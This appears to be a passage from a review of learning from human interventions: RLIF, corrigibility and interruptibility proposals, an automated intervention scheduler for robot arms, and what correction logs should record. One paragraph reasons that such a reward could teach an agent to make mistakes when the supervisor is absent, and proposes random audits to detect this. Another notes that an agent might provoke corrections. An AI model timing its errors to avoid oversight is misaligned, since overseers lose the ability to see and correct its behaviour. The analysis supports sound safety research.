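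They explain this by considering all the policies that lead to the fewest interventions. If the supervisor steps in at every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy is left, but if the supervisor steps in only at one dangerous moment, many policies are left, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RLIF then chooses among these policies as though every outcome were worth zero, with a preference for varied actions, so its reward doesn't favor landing over hovering.

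Their remedy keeps the agent close to the policy it started with. It maximises

−(interventions) − ω × (difference from the starting policy)

where ω sets how strongly the agent resists change. A craft that already knew roughly how to land kept trying to land and learned to do it more slowly. The method improved on the starting policy across supervisors who gave more or less information, and Pronovost and colleagues prove that in theory it never increases the rate of interventions. But it can't supply a purpose that the starting policy lacks, and if that policy has a bad habit that nobody objects to, the agent keeps it.

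The lander avoided correction in full view, but an agent might also learn to act when nobody is looking. Suppose a supervisor catches 60 percent of mistakes while in the room and 5 percent while outside it. An agent that makes ten mistakes in the room can expect six penalties. Halving its mistakes would reduce that to three, while making all ten when the supervisor is out would reduce it to 0.5. The training signal therefore rewards the change of timing more than the improvement. This prediction follows from the form of the reward, and Pronovost and colleagues did not test it. A sensible precaution is to check a random sample of unsupervised work and count mistakes separately from corrections. If corrections fall but mistakes in the sample don't, the agent is avoiding the supervisor.

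Another remedy is to give the agent nothing to gain by avoiding interruptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) groups the proposals under indifference, ignorance and uncertainty. The off-switch game relies on uncertainty, and the payment that Carey criticised is a form of indifference. Under ignorance, the agent plans as though no interruption will happen. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already do this because they estimate what an action is worth if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that such methods can learn the same policy as they would without interruptions. *The Veto Variable* notes that the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the limit of endless learning. An agent that learns as if nobody had interrupted it also can't use the interruption as evidence.

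*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for changing an agent's existing goal so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and neither prevents nor causes the press. An extension covers any new agents that the agent creates.

Rewarding corrections carries the opposite risk, that the agent will provoke them. Teegavarapu and colleagues give a bonus for steps under human control, but its influence shrinks as takeovers become rarer and make up less of the training data.

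### Agents that decide when to step in

When people can't watch a robot all the time, a program can do some of the watching. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a scheduler that chooses what controls a robot arm as it learns a task. The scheduler can leave the arm to the learning policy, steer it back to the path of a successful demonstration, or hand it to a program that plans movements from the positions of the objects. Each call for help reduces the scheduler's reward. The scheduler must also withhold help for a while at intervals, because constant help would hide how well the policy performs alone. A person can still override everything.

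Over five real tasks, people controlled the arm for 0.77 percent of training steps, compared with 54.03 percent under HIL-SERL, in which an operator makes all the corrections. The final policies succeeded 89.67 percent of the time, compared with 83.67 percent for HIL-SERL. The learning policy still had help for 56.04 percent of steps on average, nearly all of it automatic. In one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent as it improved.

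Lin and colleagues tried removing the planning program on two tasks, and without it the final policies never succeeded on either. The system can detect some mistakes and perform some fixes because engineers have already described the task to it. It cannot detect that someone finds the mug too high, unless the mug happened to be carried low in the demonstration. This suits the division between stopping and teaching, since a program can take over routine rescues while people keep the override and give the corrections that express what they want.

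### What to record

A log of corrections can misstate what people wanted. Suppose a robot is about to move 10 centimetres to the right, and the person wants it to move 10 centimetres to the left. They manage to shift the action only 30 percent of the way to their choice:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 centimetres to the right

Seventy percent of the logged action is the robot's own. A robot that copies the logged action learns to move right, which the person was trying to prevent. If the log also includes the robot's intended action, subtracting that from the logged action gives a change of 6 centimetres to the left. Dividing this by 0.3 recovers the full change the person wanted, but only if someone knows that the person's share was 30 percent.

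These mixtures also make corrections hard to take back. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) asked whether a robot corrected by several people can forget one person's corrections, for example after that person moves out. They simulated three users who took turns over 12 sessions, and trained the robot after each session. Because the users were programs, the researchers could rerun the whole history without one of them and use the resulting robot as the target for forgetting.

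When users took over completely, repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order came as close to the target as random variation in training allows. Retraining on everything except the removed person's data at once did not, because it lost the order. When users instead nudged the robot by 20 to 60 percent, no method reached the target. The other users' logged actions included the robot's own action, which the removed person had shaped. Rebuilding the nudges from the users' true wishes helped only partly, because the removed person had also affected which situations the others encountered.

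Xu's group found that pushes make better training data than takeovers, and this result adds a disadvantage in a shared kitchen. In Pathak and Krishna's study, the nudges were blended commands rather than forces on an arm, and the users never changed their minds, so real pushes need to be tested separately.

Continuing to train without the person doesn't fully remove their influence either. In one test, a removed user had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall. After eight more rounds with users who all preferred the other gap, 15 percent of the habit remained, because training still reused the old corrections. Deleting those corrections as well reduced it to 2 percent. The log was less useful for assigning blame. It was enough to identify one clearly harmful user in 85 to 95 percent of runs, but for six users with random preferences, using it to rank their influence worked no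 better than counting their corrections.

| What to record | What it is for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's intended action beside the executed one | Separating the person's change from the agent's plan | Simulated robots |
| Who corrected, with the order, random seed and length of each update | Repeating the training without one person | Simulated robots |
| Whether anyone was watching | Not mistaking absence for approval | Inferred from studies of both kinds of agent |
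| Why the person stopped the agent or took over | Not penalising it for a takeover to enter a password | Inferred from software use |

For a coding agent, the first row means saving the draft as well as the edited version. The log is a privacy risk because it contains the corrections of the person who asked to be removed. Every copy of the policy saved after that person's first session also contains them. Pathak and Krishna say that an operator has to delete the log and these copies once the retraining is done.
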